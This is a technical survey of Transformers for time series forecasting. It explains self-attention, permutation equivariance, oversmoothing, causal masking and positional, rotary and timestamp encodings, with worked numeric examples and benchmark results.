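# Locality, recurrence and seasonality in Transformers for time series forecasting

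## Inductive bias, self-attention and time series forecasting

A time series is a sequence of measurements ordered in time, usually at regular intervals, such as a town's hourly electricity use or a currency's daily value. Forecasting means predicting the next values from past ones. Statisticians have done this since the 1970s with formulas that weight recent values and errors. Neural networks became common in the 2010s, and around 2020 forecasters began to adopt the Transformer, a neural network that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues designed for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Its core operation is self-attention, which replaces each element of a sequence with a weighted average of all the elements, with weights that depend on how well the elements match.

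A translation model has to link words that may be far apart in a sentence. Forecasting electricity demand mostly requires the last few hours of data, a running estimate of the current level, and demand at the same hour on earlier days. Self-attention has no built-in preference for any of these. Researchers have tried many ways of restoring such preferences, and they still disagree about how much attention contributes to forecasting, given how well simple linear models perform.

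### The forecasting task

Forecasters usually treat a time series as a sum of parts. *Time Series Analysis in Machine Learning* (Pagliaro and Anzalone, 2026) uses the classical split into a long-term trend, a seasonal component and a random residual. The trend is a persistent rise or fall, seasonality is fluctuation that repeats with a fixed period, and the residual is the remaining variation, which past values do not help to predict. In a town's electricity demand, the trend might be slow growth as people buy heat pumps, while the seasonal pattern repeats every 24 hours, with an evening peak, and every 168 hours, with a quiet weekend.

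"Seasonal" here means repeating with a fixed period. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Time-Series Forecasting in 10 Years*, distinguish seasonal patterns from looser cycles, whose rises and falls recur without a fixed period. Sunspots are close to the looser kind. *SteerCast* (2026), a paper on forecasting by retrieval, describes their cycle as lasting roughly 11 years, with a height that varies a lot from one cycle to the next. A rule that copies the value from exactly 11 years earlier will get the height wrong, and soon the timing too.

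A forecasting model takes the last *L* values of a series, its look-back window, and predicts the next *H* values, its horizon. If *H* is 1, this is one-step forecasting. There are two main ways to forecast longer horizons. A one-step model can add each prediction to its window and use it to predict the next value. *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2022) calls this iterated multi-step forecasting. Errors accumulate with this method because, in an hourly series, the forecast for hour 24 depends on 23 earlier forecasts, each a little wrong. In direct multi-step forecasting, one model predicts all *H* values at once, using only measured values.

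Iterated forecasts have lower variance, as Zeng and colleagues note, and make sense when the horizon is short and the one-step model is very accurate. Direct forecasts do better over long horizons or when a good one-step model is hard to obtain. Pagliaro and Anzalone use "direct" only for methods that train a separate model for each future step, and call a single model that predicts all steps "multi-output". Wang and colleagues use "direct" for the single model, which is the approach most neural forecasters now take.

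### Benchmarks and error measures

Most of the evidence on Transformers in forecasting comes from a few public datasets. The sizes and intervals below are from *The Forecast After the Forecast* (2026), a paper on correcting finished forecasts, and *GatedLinear* (2026), which proposes a linear forecaster.

| Dataset | What it records | Variables | Time steps | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1, ETTh2 | Oil temperature and load of electricity transformers in China, 2016–2018 | 7 | 17,420 each | 1 hour |
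| ETTm1, ETTm2 | The same transformers | 7 | 69,680 each | 15 minutes |
| Electricity | Consumption of 321 clients, 2012–2014 | 321 | 26,304 | 1 hour |
| Traffic | Road occupancy on San Francisco Bay Area freeways, 2015–2016 | 862 | 17,544 | 1 hour |
| Weather | Meteorological readings at one German station, 2020 | 21 | 52,696 | 10 minutes |
| Exchange-Rate | Currencies of eight countries, 1990–2016 | 8 | 7,588 | 1 day |

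ETT stands for Electricity Transformer Temperature, where "transformer" means the electrical device. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2020) collected the data for *Informer*, an early Transformer for long-horizon forecasting. Each time step records the oil temperature and six measures of load. Their paper also uses a "Weather" dataset, but it contains hourly records from nearly 1,600 places in the United States, so errors on it can't be compared with errors on the German dataset of the same name.

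*Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (2026) describes the usual protocol. Researchers split each series chronologically into training, validation and test sets, in the ratio 6:2:2 for ETT and 7:1:2 for the other datasets. They standardize each variable using its training mean and standard deviation, then slide a 96-step look-back window along the series and score forecasts for the next 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps.

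The standard 96-step window covers four days of hourly data, but only one day of ETTm and sixteen hours of Weather. It therefore does not reach back to the same time on the previous day for Weather, 144 steps before the forecast point, or to the same hour in the previous week for Electricity and Traffic, 168 steps before it. *GatedLinear* sets its cycle length to 144 and 168 for these datasets. For the daily Exchange-Rate data it uses 24, which matches no natural cycle. It is hard to see what length would, since *SteerCast* describes exchange rates as lacking obvious periodic structure. This makes the dataset a useful check on models designed for periodic data.

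Two error measures dominate. With $y_i$ for the true value, $\hat{y}_i$ for the forecast and $n$ for the number of values,

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-\hat{y}_i)^2, \qquad \text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|y_i-\hat{y}_i|.$$

Mean squared error (MSE) penalises large misses more heavily than mean absolute error (MAE) does. A forecast that misses by 2 every time has an MAE of 2 and an MSE of 4, while one that misses by 1 three times and by 5 once has the same MAE and an MSE of 7. Researchers compute both on standardised data, so always predicting the training average gives a rough baseline MSE of about 1, provided the test period varies about as much as the training period did. Both measures compare forecast and truth point by point, so a forecast peak with the right shape and height that comes an hour late adds error both at the time of the real peak and at the time it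 was forecast.

### Inductive bias

Suppose a town has one week of hourly demand data, 168 values, and wants a model that uses 96 hours to predict the next 24. The simplest model predicts each future hour as a weighted sum of the past 96. Sliding the window along the week yields 49 training examples. For each future hour, this gives 49 equations in 96 unknown weights, so in general infinitely many sets of weights fit the data perfectly but give different forecasts for the next day.

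When several sets of weights fit the data equally well, something besides the data has to decide between them. One modeller might favour weights on the last few hours because demand changes smoothly, while another might favour weights on the same hour of previous days. Each preference is an inductive bias, an assumption that makes a model prefer some solutions before it has seen data. In *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks*, Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues (2018) explain that such an assumption can be built into a prior distribution, a penalty on large weights, or the network's architecture. The architecture matters most for Transformers.

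A good inductive bias reduces the amount of data a model needs. The rule "tomorrow at six equals today at six" needs no training and may forecast a normal week quite well. On a public holiday, however, it wrongly predicts a working-day peak, and training cannot correct this because the rule has no parameters to adjust. Battaglia and colleagues describe a trade-off in which a bias gives up flexibility so that a model can learn from fewer examples, while a mismatched bias hurts performance by constraining the model too much. They also argue that cheap data made weak biases a sensible choice in much of modern deep learning, because a flexible model with enough examples can find the structure by itself. It is less clear whether forecasters have enough examples, since the longest series in the table above has under 70,000 time steps.

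### Locality and recurrence

Convolutional networks build in locality, the assumption that nearby time steps, and the shape they form together, matter most. The basic operation is

$$y_t = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} w_k\, x_{t-k},$$

where $x_t$ is the input at time $t$, the $w_k$ are learned weights and $K$ is the width of the kernel, as engineers call the set of weights. With three weights of one third each, the output is the average of the last three hours. With the two weights 1 and −1 it is the change since the previous hour. Nothing older than $K-1$ steps has any influence on $y_t$. And the same weights apply at every $t$, so a steep morning rise produces the same response wherever it falls in the window. Battaglia and colleagues call these two assumptions locality and translation invariance, and they attribute the success of convolution on photographs to the fact that neighbouring pixels vary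 together, more so the closer they are. Hourly demand behaves much the same way over short spans.

Small convolution kernels have a limited reach. With three weights per kernel, each extra layer extends the reach by two steps, so covering 96 hours of hourly data takes 48 layers. Dilated convolution needs only six layers because its kernels skip steps, and the gap doubles from layer to layer.

Recurrent networks assume something else, that a model can process a series by carrying a state forward. Recurrence means computing that state step by step, each from the previous state and the new input:

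$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t).$$

Here $h_t$ is a vector that summarises the inputs up to time $t$, and $f$ is the same learned function at every step. In the basic version given by Pagliaro and Anzalone, $f$ multiplies the input and the previous state by weight matrices, adds a constant and applies a squashing function such as tanh.

Suppose a recurrent network's state is a single number, updated by $h_t = 0.3\,x_t + 0.7\,h_{t-1}$. This is a form of exponential smoothing, which forecasters used long before neural networks. With hourly data, unrolling the update gives the current hour a weight of 0.3, the previous hour 0.21, the one before that 0.147, and the same hour yesterday about 0.00006. The update makes the weights fade with age, without anyone setting them individually. In a trained recurrent network, the influence of past inputs can fade more slowly, and the LSTM (long short-term memory),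 a popular variant, has learned gates that control what the state keeps. But the state still has a fixed size, and everything the forecast needs from the past has to fit into it.

Using the same function at every step also assumes that the rules do not depend on the time. Battaglia and colleagues give the example that the outcome of a sequence of physical events should not depend on the time of day. Electricity demand, however, does. Neither recurrent nor convolutional networks assume seasonality. A recurrent network can model the daily pattern only if its state learns to track the hour, and a three-hour convolutional kernel covers too little of the day to capture it.

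### Self-attention step by step

Self-attention compares units called tokens. In the simplest forecaster, each token is one time step, and a learned map turns the value or values measured at that step into a vector. The layer then multiplies each token by three learned matrices to get its query, key and value vectors. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (Chen and Wang, 2026) explains what follows for a forecasting window.

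Take the token for six o'clock this evening. The layer computes the dot product of its query with the key of every token in the window, itself included. Each dot product, divided by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, is a score. The softmax function turns the scores into weights: it takes the exponential of each and divides by the sum of all the exponentials, so the weights are positive and add up to one. The new vector for six o'clock is the average of all the values under those weights. For the whole window at once, with the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$,

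$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V.$$

Suppose the window holds only three tokens, and the scores for this evening's query are 2 for six o'clock yesterday evening, −1 for three this morning and 1 for the token itself. The exponentials are 7.39, 0.37 and 2.72, which normalize to weights of 0.705, 0.035 and 0.26, so most of the new vector comes from yesterday evening.

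Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps training workable. If the entries of a query and a key are independent with variance 1, their dot product has variance $d$. With $d = 64$, the size Vaswani and colleagues used, unscaled scores would typically differ by 8 or more, and the exponential turns a gap of 8 into a ratio of about 3,000 to 1. Nearly all the weight would go to one token, and the gradients would almost vanish.

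A convolution has one weight for each distance $k$, fixed after training, whereas self-attention recomputes its weights for every window from the content of the tokens. The distance between two tokens does not appear in the attention formula, so shuffling the inputs shuffles the outputs in the same way (permutation equivariance). Convolution weights can also be negative, which lets a single kernel measure the change from one hour to the next. Because the weights in an attention head are never negative, as Chen and Wang point out, a single head can only average. To subtract one hour from another, the network has to combine several heads or use other parts of the block.

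Vaswani and colleagues run eight attention operations, called heads, side by side, each with its own matrices. Multiple heads let the network use different kinds of match at once, which a single average would blur. In a forecaster, one head might weight the same hour on earlier days while another weights the most recent hours, though nothing forces them to. The network joins the eight outputs and multiplies the result by one more matrix. A residual connection then adds back the token's original vector so that averaging does not erase its content, and a normalisation step keeps the numbers in a steady range. The last part is a feed-forward layer, which acts on each token separately and has its own residual connection. It consists of two matrix multiplications with a simple nonlinear function between them. Information passes between time steps only in the attention step. The original Transformer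 stacks six such blocks to read the input and six slightly larger ones to write the output.

A causal mask prevents each position in a sequence from attending to later ones. Suppose a model trains on a 96-hour sequence by predicting the next hour at every position. The correct answer for position 50 is the input at position 51, so without a mask the model could copy it. The mask sets the score of every later position to minus infinity. Since the exponential of minus infinity is zero, those positions get no weight, and the remaining weights still add up to one. Direct forecasters often omit the mask. Chen and Wang note that tokens can attend in both directions without leakage if the whole look-back window comes before the first hour to be forecast.

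### Why forecasters took up Transformers

Self-attention was attractive for time series forecasting because it shortens the path between distant time steps. In hourly data, a value from a week ago must pass through 168 updates to affect a recurrent network's current state. During training, the gradient passes back through the same updates, and repeated multiplication tends to make it vanish or explode. Vaswani and colleagues compared architectures by the longest path between any two positions in a sequence of length $n$. This path grows in proportion to $n$ for a recurrent network and with the logarithm of $n$ for dilated convolution. For self-attention it stays constant, because any past step is one operation away.

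Zhou and colleagues gave this, along with the lack of recurrence, as their reason for using the Transformer for long horizons. They also objected to how much computation it requires. Each attention head scores every token against every token, which takes 9,216 scores for a window of 96 steps and 518,400 for a window of 720. *Informer* therefore computes attention for only the most informative queries. Its decoder, the part that produces the output, is built for direct forecasting. To predict a week of hourly temperatures, the decoder receives the five known days before that week, followed by placeholders that contain only the dates and hours to be forecast, with zeros in place of the temperatures. It then predicts all 168 values in one pass.

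The drawback of the short path is that self-attention places every hour in the window at the same distance, so the previous hour is no closer than last Tuesday. A recurrent network places the previous hour closer by construction, and a convolution separates the nearest hours from everything beyond its kernel.

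## How self-attention treats order and distance

Self-attention without positional information is permutation equivariant, which can be proved in a few lines of matrix algebra. Several of its difficulties with time series follow from this property.

### The effect of shuffling the window

Stack the tokens as the rows of a matrix $X$, so that $Q = XW_Q$, $K = XW_K$ and $V = XW_V$. A permutation matrix $P$ has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere, so $PX$ has the same rows as $X$ in a new order. Its transpose reverses the shuffle, which means $P^{\top}P = I$. Shuffling the input turns $Q$, $K$ and $V$ into $PQ$, $PK$ and $PV$, and the scores become

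$$(PQ)(PK)^{\top} = P\,(QK^{\top})\,P^{\top}.$$

This is the old score matrix with its rows and columns reordered in the same way. Softmax handles each row separately and treats every entry in a row by the same rule, so the weight matrix $A$ becomes $PAP^{\top}$. Multiplying by the shuffled values gives

$$(PAP^{\top})(PV) = PA(P^{\top}P)V = PAV,$$

and therefore $\text{Attention}(PX) = P \cdot \text{Attention}(X)$. The textbook *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026) gives the same proof. The feed-forward layer and the residual connection act on each token separately, so a stack of whole blocks has the property too.

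Suppose three hours of standardised demand are 1, 0 and 2, each token is a single number, and all three learned matrices equal 1. The score of a pair is then the product of the two numbers.

| Token | Weight on 1 | Weight on 0 | Weight on 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.665 | 1.58 |
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 0.867 | 1.85 |

If the hours are reordered so that their values are 2, 1, 0, the scores for the token with value 1 change from 1, 0 and 2 to 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials still add up to 11.11, every value keeps its weight, and the token's output is still 1.58. The three outputs are now 1.85, 1.58 and 1.00, which are the old ones in the new order.

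### Equivariance and invariance

Self-attention is permutation-equivariant, so reordering its inputs reorders its outputs in the same way, $f(PX) = Pf(X)$. Much of the forecasting literature calls it "permutation-invariant", but an invariant function, such as a sum or a maximum, gives the same result whatever the order of its inputs, $f(PX) = f(X)$. *Set Transformer* (Lee, Lee et al., 2018) uses both properties in a network for unordered sets. Its attention blocks are equivariant, and the network becomes invariant only when a final pooling step merges the outputs into one.

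Whether the order of the window affects the forecast depends on how the model uses the output vectors. If it averages them, order has no effect. In the example above, the average is 1.48 for both orders. If it uses only the last token's output, the forecast depends on which hour is most recent but not on the order of the earlier hours. Many models instead join all the output vectors into one long vector and multiply it by a matrix. The matrix has separate weights for each position, so order does affect the forecast, but only after attention has compared the tokens.

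*The Power of Architecture* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared such output layers on eight forecasting datasets. Joining the vectors of the whole sequence gave the lowest average error on all eight. On ETTh1, its MSE was 0.410, compared with 0.474 for a shared map applied to each token separately. The models also had learned positional encodings, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from restoring order.

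### Weights that depend on content

The lag between two steps has no effect on the attention weight because, as Chen and Wang point out, the layer computes each step's key from the observation at that step alone. If demand was the same one hour ago and 90 hours ago, the two hours get the same weight. A linear model has a separate coefficient for each lag, so it can learn that the previous hour matters and the hour 90 hours back does not.

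Chen and Wang also compare attention to kernel smoothing, a statistical method that estimates a value at one point by averaging the observations near it. Attention measures nearness by comparing learned query and key vectors, so an hour from last Tuesday can be nearer than the previous hour.

Self-attention also loses local shape. Suppose demand rises through 40, 45 and 50 one morning and falls through 60, 55 and 50 one evening. A forecaster would expect about 55 after the first 50 and about 45 after the second. But with one time step per token and no positional information, the two 50s have the same key, query and value vectors. Li, Jin and colleagues (2019) identified this weakness in an early paper on Transformers for forecasting, *Enhancing the Locality and Breaking the Memory Bottleneck of Transformer*. They argue that whether a reading is an anomaly, a turning point or part of the usual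 pattern depends on its neighbours, which matching single points ignores. Their remedy, a convolution over several steps, distinguishes the two 50s.

Adding layers does not help if both 50s are in the same window. Swapping two identical tokens leaves $X$ unchanged, so by the equivariance result the two 50s have identical outputs. The next layer therefore receives identical tokens, and the same argument applies at every layer. If the two 50s are in separate windows, their outputs can differ because one 50 appears with lower values and the other with higher ones. But the model still can't distinguish 40, 45, 50 from 45, 40, 50 if it reads its forecast from the last token.

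Real measurements seldom repeat exactly, but 50.0 and 50.1 have nearly the same key, so the problem remains in practice. It is worst when a token holds a single number, because a token that combines seven variables has more content to distinguish it.

The same argument applies to future steps. Some models, such as *Informer*, append placeholder tokens for the hours to be forecast. If those placeholders were all zeros with no date or position information, they would have identical outputs, and a model that applied the same final map to each would predict the same value for every hour.

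Single-number tokens have another limitation, which the table above illustrates. The token with value 1 gives most of its weight to the value 2, and less to itself. If a linear map produces the queries and keys, then for a fixed query the score can only rise or fall steadily as the other token's value grows. A first-layer head can therefore favour high values or low values, but not values close to a particular number, such as 50. Later layers can, because they come after a nonlinear feed-forward step.

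### Averaging and smoothing

A single head can only average its value vectors, so its output always lies within their range. To compute the latest change, $x_t - x_{t-1}$, the network can take $x_t$ from the residual connection and use a later matrix to negate a head's output, but that head has to put all its weight on step $t-1$.

Without positional information, self-attention cannot tell which value came just before the latest one. For example, the latest change is +5 in the window 60, 45, 50 and −10 in the window 45, 60, 50. The two windows differ only in the order of the earlier values, so the output for the last token is the same in both, and the network cannot recover the change from it, however many heads or layers it has. The network can still compute the difference between the latest value and some average of the window, because that difference does not depend on the order of the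 earlier values.

Signal processing offers another description of the averaging. The Fourier transform writes a series as a sum of waves, and a low-pass filter keeps the slow waves while weakening the fast ones. Shin, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *An Attentive Inductive Bias for Sequential Recommendation beyond the Self-Attention*, proved that any softmax attention matrix is a low-pass filter in the following sense. Apply the same matrix $A$ to a signal $x$ again and again, and the fast part (HFC, high-frequency components) vanishes relative to the slow part (LFC, low-frequency components):

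$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\frac{\lVert \text{HFC}[A^t x]\rVert}{\lVert \text{LFC}[A^t x]\rVert} = 0.$$

The proof uses the Perron–Frobenius theorem on positive matrices. Repeated averaging with positive weights pulls every token towards a common value, whatever the queries and keys are. With the weights from the three-token example, the gap between the highest and lowest token values falls from 2 to 0.85, 0.33 and 0.13 after one, two and three rounds of averaging.

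Sequential recommendation, the task of predicting the next item a user will choose, uses very different data from electricity demand. Shin and colleagues used histories of product reviews, film ratings and music listening, in which each token is an item. In these histories, a slow wave represents a lasting taste and a fast one represents a sudden new interest. On the music data, they found that the output vectors became more and more alike in deeper models, an effect called oversmoothing.

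They then mixed attention with a Fourier filter that learns only how strongly to scale the high frequencies. On Amazon beauty products, the model's top 20 included the user's actual next item in 12.7% of cases with attention alone, 13.4% with the filter alone and 13.7% with both. The filter alone beat attention alone on five of six datasets.

The theorem does not depend on the kind of data, but it describes the limit of applying one fixed matrix many times without a residual connection. A single layer does not necessarily blur a daily cycle. If evening peaks attend mostly to other evening peaks and nights to other nights, the layer keeps the cycle and averages out only the differences between days.

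The residual connection also changes the result. Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner (2024) showed this for a simplified layer with fixed attention in *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing*. Each layer multiplies each component of the signal by $1 + \lambda_H\lambda_A$, where $\lambda_A$ is an eigenvalue of the attention matrix and $\lambda_H$ is an eigenvalue of the combined value and output weights. The part that all tokens share has $\lambda_A = 1$. The other two eigenvalues in the three-token example are 0.38 and 0.06. With $\lambda_H = -0.5$, each layer halves the shared part but keeps 81% and 97% of the other two, so the tokens become less alike.

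Dovonon and colleagues found that features grew more similar with depth in image models trained on the large ImageNet dataset, but less similar in a small model trained on CIFAR images.

There is less evidence from forecasting itself. *Filter then Attend* (2025) puts a learned frequency filter in front of a Transformer forecaster. On an artificial signal made of a slow, a medium and a fast sine wave, the filter improved the fit and amplified the medium and fast frequencies most, as one would expect if the attention layers were weakening them. On other data, the filter again amplified higher frequencies more in two models with fairly standard attention, but not in a third that uses different attention mechanisms.

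*FAiT* (2026) uses $I - A$ alongside the attention matrix $A$ in its attention layer. $A$ gives a weighted average of the tokens that each token attends to, $I - A$ gives the token minus that average, and learned gates mix the two. In the paper, "high frequency" means variation between tokens that attend to each other, which need not be fast change in time.

### Attention without a causal mask

Hegazy, Mahoney and Erichson (2026), in *Recency Biased Causal Attention for Time-series Forecasting*, point out that most leading Transformer forecasters apply no causal mask to the look-back window. These include Informer and PatchTST, a widely used model whose tokens are patches of consecutive steps. In these models, the vector for Monday morning takes in information from Wednesday. The tokens therefore no longer reflect the direction in which the series developed, although no future values leak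 into the forecast.

*Transformer Dissection* (2019) proves that a causal mask also breaks the symmetry under shuffling. In the order 1, 0, 2, the token with value 2 comes last, so it takes a weighted average over all three tokens and its output is 1.85. In the order 2, 1, 0, it comes first and can attend only to itself, so its output is 2. The last token in the window attends to every token with or without the mask, so the mask doesn't change its output in a one-layer model. Order affects its output only from the second layer on, through earlier tokens that have each averaged over a different stretch of the past.

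A mask alone provides order information that is of limited use for forecasting. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) trained models on artificial classification tasks in which the answer depended on either the first or the last item of a sequence. Models with positional encodings learned both cases. Models with a mask but no encoding learned only to prefer the first item, whereas forecasting usually depends on the latest item.

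Experiments have given conflicting results on whether masking improves forecasts. *TimeFormer* (2025) adds a mask on the grounds that two-way attention is unsuitable for series in which influence runs from past to future. Hegazy and colleagues tested the mask by itself in a modified PatchTST and found that it beat standard attention. Shen and colleagues found instead that their two-way model had a lower average MSE than the fully masked one on seven of eight datasets (0.474 against 0.552 on ETTh1, and 1.342 against 2.124 on a small dataset of illness records). On Electricity and Traffic the two were within 0.001 of each other. When they cut the training data for the larger datasets to as little as 5%, the masked model fell well behind, and the gap closed as they added data back.

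The two teams may disagree partly because they masked different things. Shen and colleagues put placeholder tokens for the future into the same sequence as the past, so their mask also restricted how those placeholders exchange information. Hegazy and colleagues' model attends only within the observed window and forecasts with a linear layer on top. The choice of mask seems to matter little with a long window and plenty of training data.

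### Flexibility and long lags

Attention's lack of built-in assumptions has advantages. In hourly data, a fixed coefficient for lag 24 is right on most days but wrong on Mondays, when the same hour yesterday was a Sunday. Chen and Wang note that a single trained attention model can weight the past differently in seasonal and trending windows. It could in principle match a sunspot maximum with the previous one, whether that came ten or twelve years earlier.

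Self-attention can use distant steps as directly as recent ones, and an attention layer needs no more parameters for a window of 720 steps than for one of 96.

Li and colleagues tested this reach on artificial series. Each series began with two 12-step waves of random height, and irrelevant waves filled the rest of the history, which ranged from 24 to 192 steps in total. The height of the final 24 steps equalled the larger of the first two heights. A three-layer Transformer stayed accurate at every history length. DeepAR, a forecaster built on a three-layer LSTM, matched it at 24 steps but became much worse from 96 on. The irrelevant waves had heights from the same random range as the first two, so a model using content alone could not have distinguished them. The Transformer was sensitive to order because it had a causal mask.

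They also examined a ten-layer Transformer trained on freeway occupancy, measured every 20 minutes. For one forecast, a head in layer 2 weighted the past in a pattern that repeated every day. In layer 6 the weights were concentrated more on weekends, and in layer 10 nearly all the weight fell on a few weekend steps. The attention formula had no built-in daily or weekly cycle, but the model's inputs included calendar information such as the hour and the day of the week.

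## What positional and timestamp encodings can and cannot supply

Most Transformer forecasters get information about order from two additions to the attention calculation. A positional encoding is a vector or score that marks a token's place in the sequence. A timestamp embedding is a learned vector for a calendar fact, such as the hour of day or the day of the week. Either can restore information that self-attention ignores, but the model still has to learn from data how to use it.

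### Vectors added to the tokens

Vaswani and colleagues added a fixed vector $p_t$ to the token at position $t$. Its entries come in pairs,

$$p_{t,2i} = \sin(\omega_i t), \qquad p_{t,2i+1} = \cos(\omega_i t), \qquad \omega_i = 10000^{-2i/d},$$

where $d$ is the length of the vector and $i$ runs from 0 to $d/2-1$. Each pair moves round a circle at its own speed as $t$ grows. With eight entries, the four frequencies are 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 radians per step, so the pairs return to their starting points after about 6.3, 63, 628 and 6,283 steps.

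The alternative is a learned encoding, a table with one trainable vector for each position. *Position Information in Transformers* (2021) notes that the two did about equally well in Vaswani and colleagues' translation tests. A learned table has no entry for positions beyond the longest training window.

In a sliding forecasting window, a token's position gives its age but not its time of day. Position 96 of a 96-hour window is always the latest hour, and position 72 is always 24 hours older. But the latest hour may be noon in one window and midnight in another.

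Adding the vectors changes the attention score. Write $W$ for the product of the query and key matrices and leave out the division by $\sqrt{d}$. The score of tokens $i$ and $j$ is then

$$(x_i+p_i)^\top W (x_j+p_j) = x_i^\top W x_j + x_i^\top W p_j + p_i^\top W x_j + p_i^\top W p_j.$$

The first term compares content with content, as before. The second and third combine content with position, so a high reading at step $i$, for instance, can raise the score of one particular position. Only the fourth depends purely on position, so only it could encode a fixed preference for certain lags.

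All four terms share the same $W$. Ke, He and Liu (2020), in *Rethinking Positional Encoding in Language Pre-training*, objected that one matrix has to serve both content and position, which are unrelated kinds of information. When they plotted the four terms for a trained language model, the two that mix content with position looked almost uniform. They dropped those two and gave position its own pair of matrices, a design called TUPE. Their evidence comes from language, where a word has little to do with its position in the sentence, so it doesn't settle whether the mixed terms are useless for electricity demand.

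### A daily cycle at lag 24

Suppose for the moment that $W$ leaves the position vectors unchanged. Yan, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *TENER*, a paper on finding names in text, proved that the fourth term then depends only on the lag $k$ between the two positions:

$$p_t^\top p_{t+k} = \sum_i \cos(\omega_i k).$$

The proof applies the identity $\cos(a-b) = \cos a\cos b + \sin a\sin b$ to each pair. With the four frequencies above, the sum is as follows.

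| Lag in hours | 0 | 1 | 6 | 12 | 23 | 24 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 4.00 | 3.54 | 3.78 | 3.20 | 0.77 | 1.66 | 2.16 |

For hourly data with a daily cycle, a forecaster would want a high score at lag 24, but the encoding gives 1.66, about half the score at lag 12, the opposite point of the cycle. Lag 24 isn't even a local peak, since lag 25 scores higher. The scores also don't fall steadily with age. Lag 6 scores higher than lag 1 because the fastest sine-cosine pair has almost completed a turn after six hours. The formula that sets the frequencies doesn't depend on the length of a day.

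Yan and colleagues point out that the sum is also the same for $k$ and $-k$, so it can't distinguish six hours earlier from six hours later. This matters for the many forecasters that use no causal mask.

### Learned projections and wider encodings

In a real model $W$ is learned and can correct some of this. Moving a position vector forward by a fixed number of steps rotates each of its sine-cosine pairs by a fixed angle, so the same matrix performs the shift at every position. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) concludes from this that a Transformer should easily learn to attend by relative position.

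If $W$ is the matrix that shifts keys forward by 24 hours, the fourth term becomes the same curve centred on lag 24, where the score is 4.00. Lags 18 and 30 score 3.78, so after the exponential they get about 80% of the weight of lag 24, though training can sharpen the contrast by scaling $W$ up. Lag 48 scores only 1.66, because no combination of waves with periods of 6.3, 63, 628 and 6,283 hours repeats every 24 hours. A head that attends to yesterday's peak this way therefore gives little weight to the peak from the day before.

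$W$ also has to be learned. When Yan and colleagues plotted the fourth term with two random matrices in place of a trained one, the dependence on distance disappeared. An untrained model therefore starts with no useful preference among lags.

Wider encodings contain more frequencies. For hourly data, a 128-entry vector includes sine-cosine pairs with periods of 22.9 and 26.5 steps, on either side of the 24-step day. With 512 entries, the nearest period is 23.8 steps, which drifts from the daily cycle by less than an hour over a four-day window. The matrix still has to select that pair from 256.

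*Improving Position Encoding of Transformers for Multivariate Time Series Classification* (Foumani, Tan and colleagues, 2023) also examines encoding width. It aims for a dot product between position vectors that falls steadily with distance, which happens with 512 entries but not with the 64 or 128 that suit small datasets. Short series have a second problem. With 128 entries and a length of 30, almost half the entries of the first and last position vectors are the same. The paper's remedy, tAPE, multiplies every frequency by $d/L$, where $L$ is the series length. This makes the similarity fall more evenly, which helps a model that needs to identify nearby time steps. It does not help with a daily cycle in hourly data, because a score that falls steadily with distance ranks lag 24 below lag 12.

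### Relative and rotary encodings

A relative encoding attaches information to the lag itself. In the first version, by Shaw and colleagues, a learned vector for each lag joins the key. The language model T5 has a simpler one, which adds a single learned number to the score:

$$\text{score}_{ij} = \frac{q_i^\top k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + b_{j-i}.$$

Here the model has a separate value for lag 24 and can raise it without changing those for lags 18 or 30. Both versions usually clip the lag, so that all lags beyond some limit share one value. A limit of 16 would suit many sentences, but in hourly data it would give the same hour yesterday, at lag 24, the same value as every other lag beyond 16.

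Foumani and colleagues use one number per lag too, $2L-1$ of them for each head, but add it after the softmax:

$$z_i = \sum_j \left(A_{ij} + w_{i-j}\right)x_j.$$

The $w$ values can be negative, unlike attention weights. In effect, the layer adds a convolution as long as the window to ordinary attention. This placement was chosen because it worked better in the paper's classification tests. The paper's explanation, that the placement keeps the positional weights sharper, is a guess.

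Rotary encoding (RoPE), now common in language models, adds nothing to the tokens. It splits the query and key vectors into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to its position. For a pair with rotation speed $\theta$, the contribution to the score is

$$|q|\,|k|\cos\big(\theta(i-j)+\varphi\big),$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two pairs before rotation. *Kairos* (2025), which introduces a pretrained forecasting model with its own variant of rotary encoding, proves that this contribution repeats with period $2\pi/\theta$ in the lag. So a pair with $\theta = 2\pi/24$ would give lags 24, 48 and 72 the same treatment. *Do Transformers Have the Ability for Periodicity Generalization?* (2026) makes the same observation for a general period and finds that Transformers with absolute encodings generalise periodic patterns much less well.

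Rotary encoding can thus express a daily cycle, but the usual frequency schedule does not contain one. A 64-dimensional head has pairs with periods of 19.9 and 26.5 steps but none at 24, the daily period of hourly data. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ClockRoPE*, argue that this schedule was designed to make attention fade over long distances and fits periodic behaviour badly. They start from the periodic curve they want attention to follow and draw the rotation frequencies from its Fourier transform. In live tests on a large video platform, this improved measures of user engagement. Recommending videos is a different task from forecasting, though daily viewing routines have something in common with a daily load curve.

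### Timestamps

*Informer* adds calendar vectors to the position vector. Its input at each step is the sum

$$\alpha u_i + p_i + \sum_{c} s_{c}(i),$$

where $u_i$ is the projected measurement, $\alpha$ is a scaling factor, usually 1, and $s_c(i)$ is a learned vector for calendar field $c$, such as the minute, hour, weekday, month or a holiday. Zhou and colleagues argued that a recurrent network hardly needs such fields because its structure already follows the series, whereas self-attention over a long horizon does.

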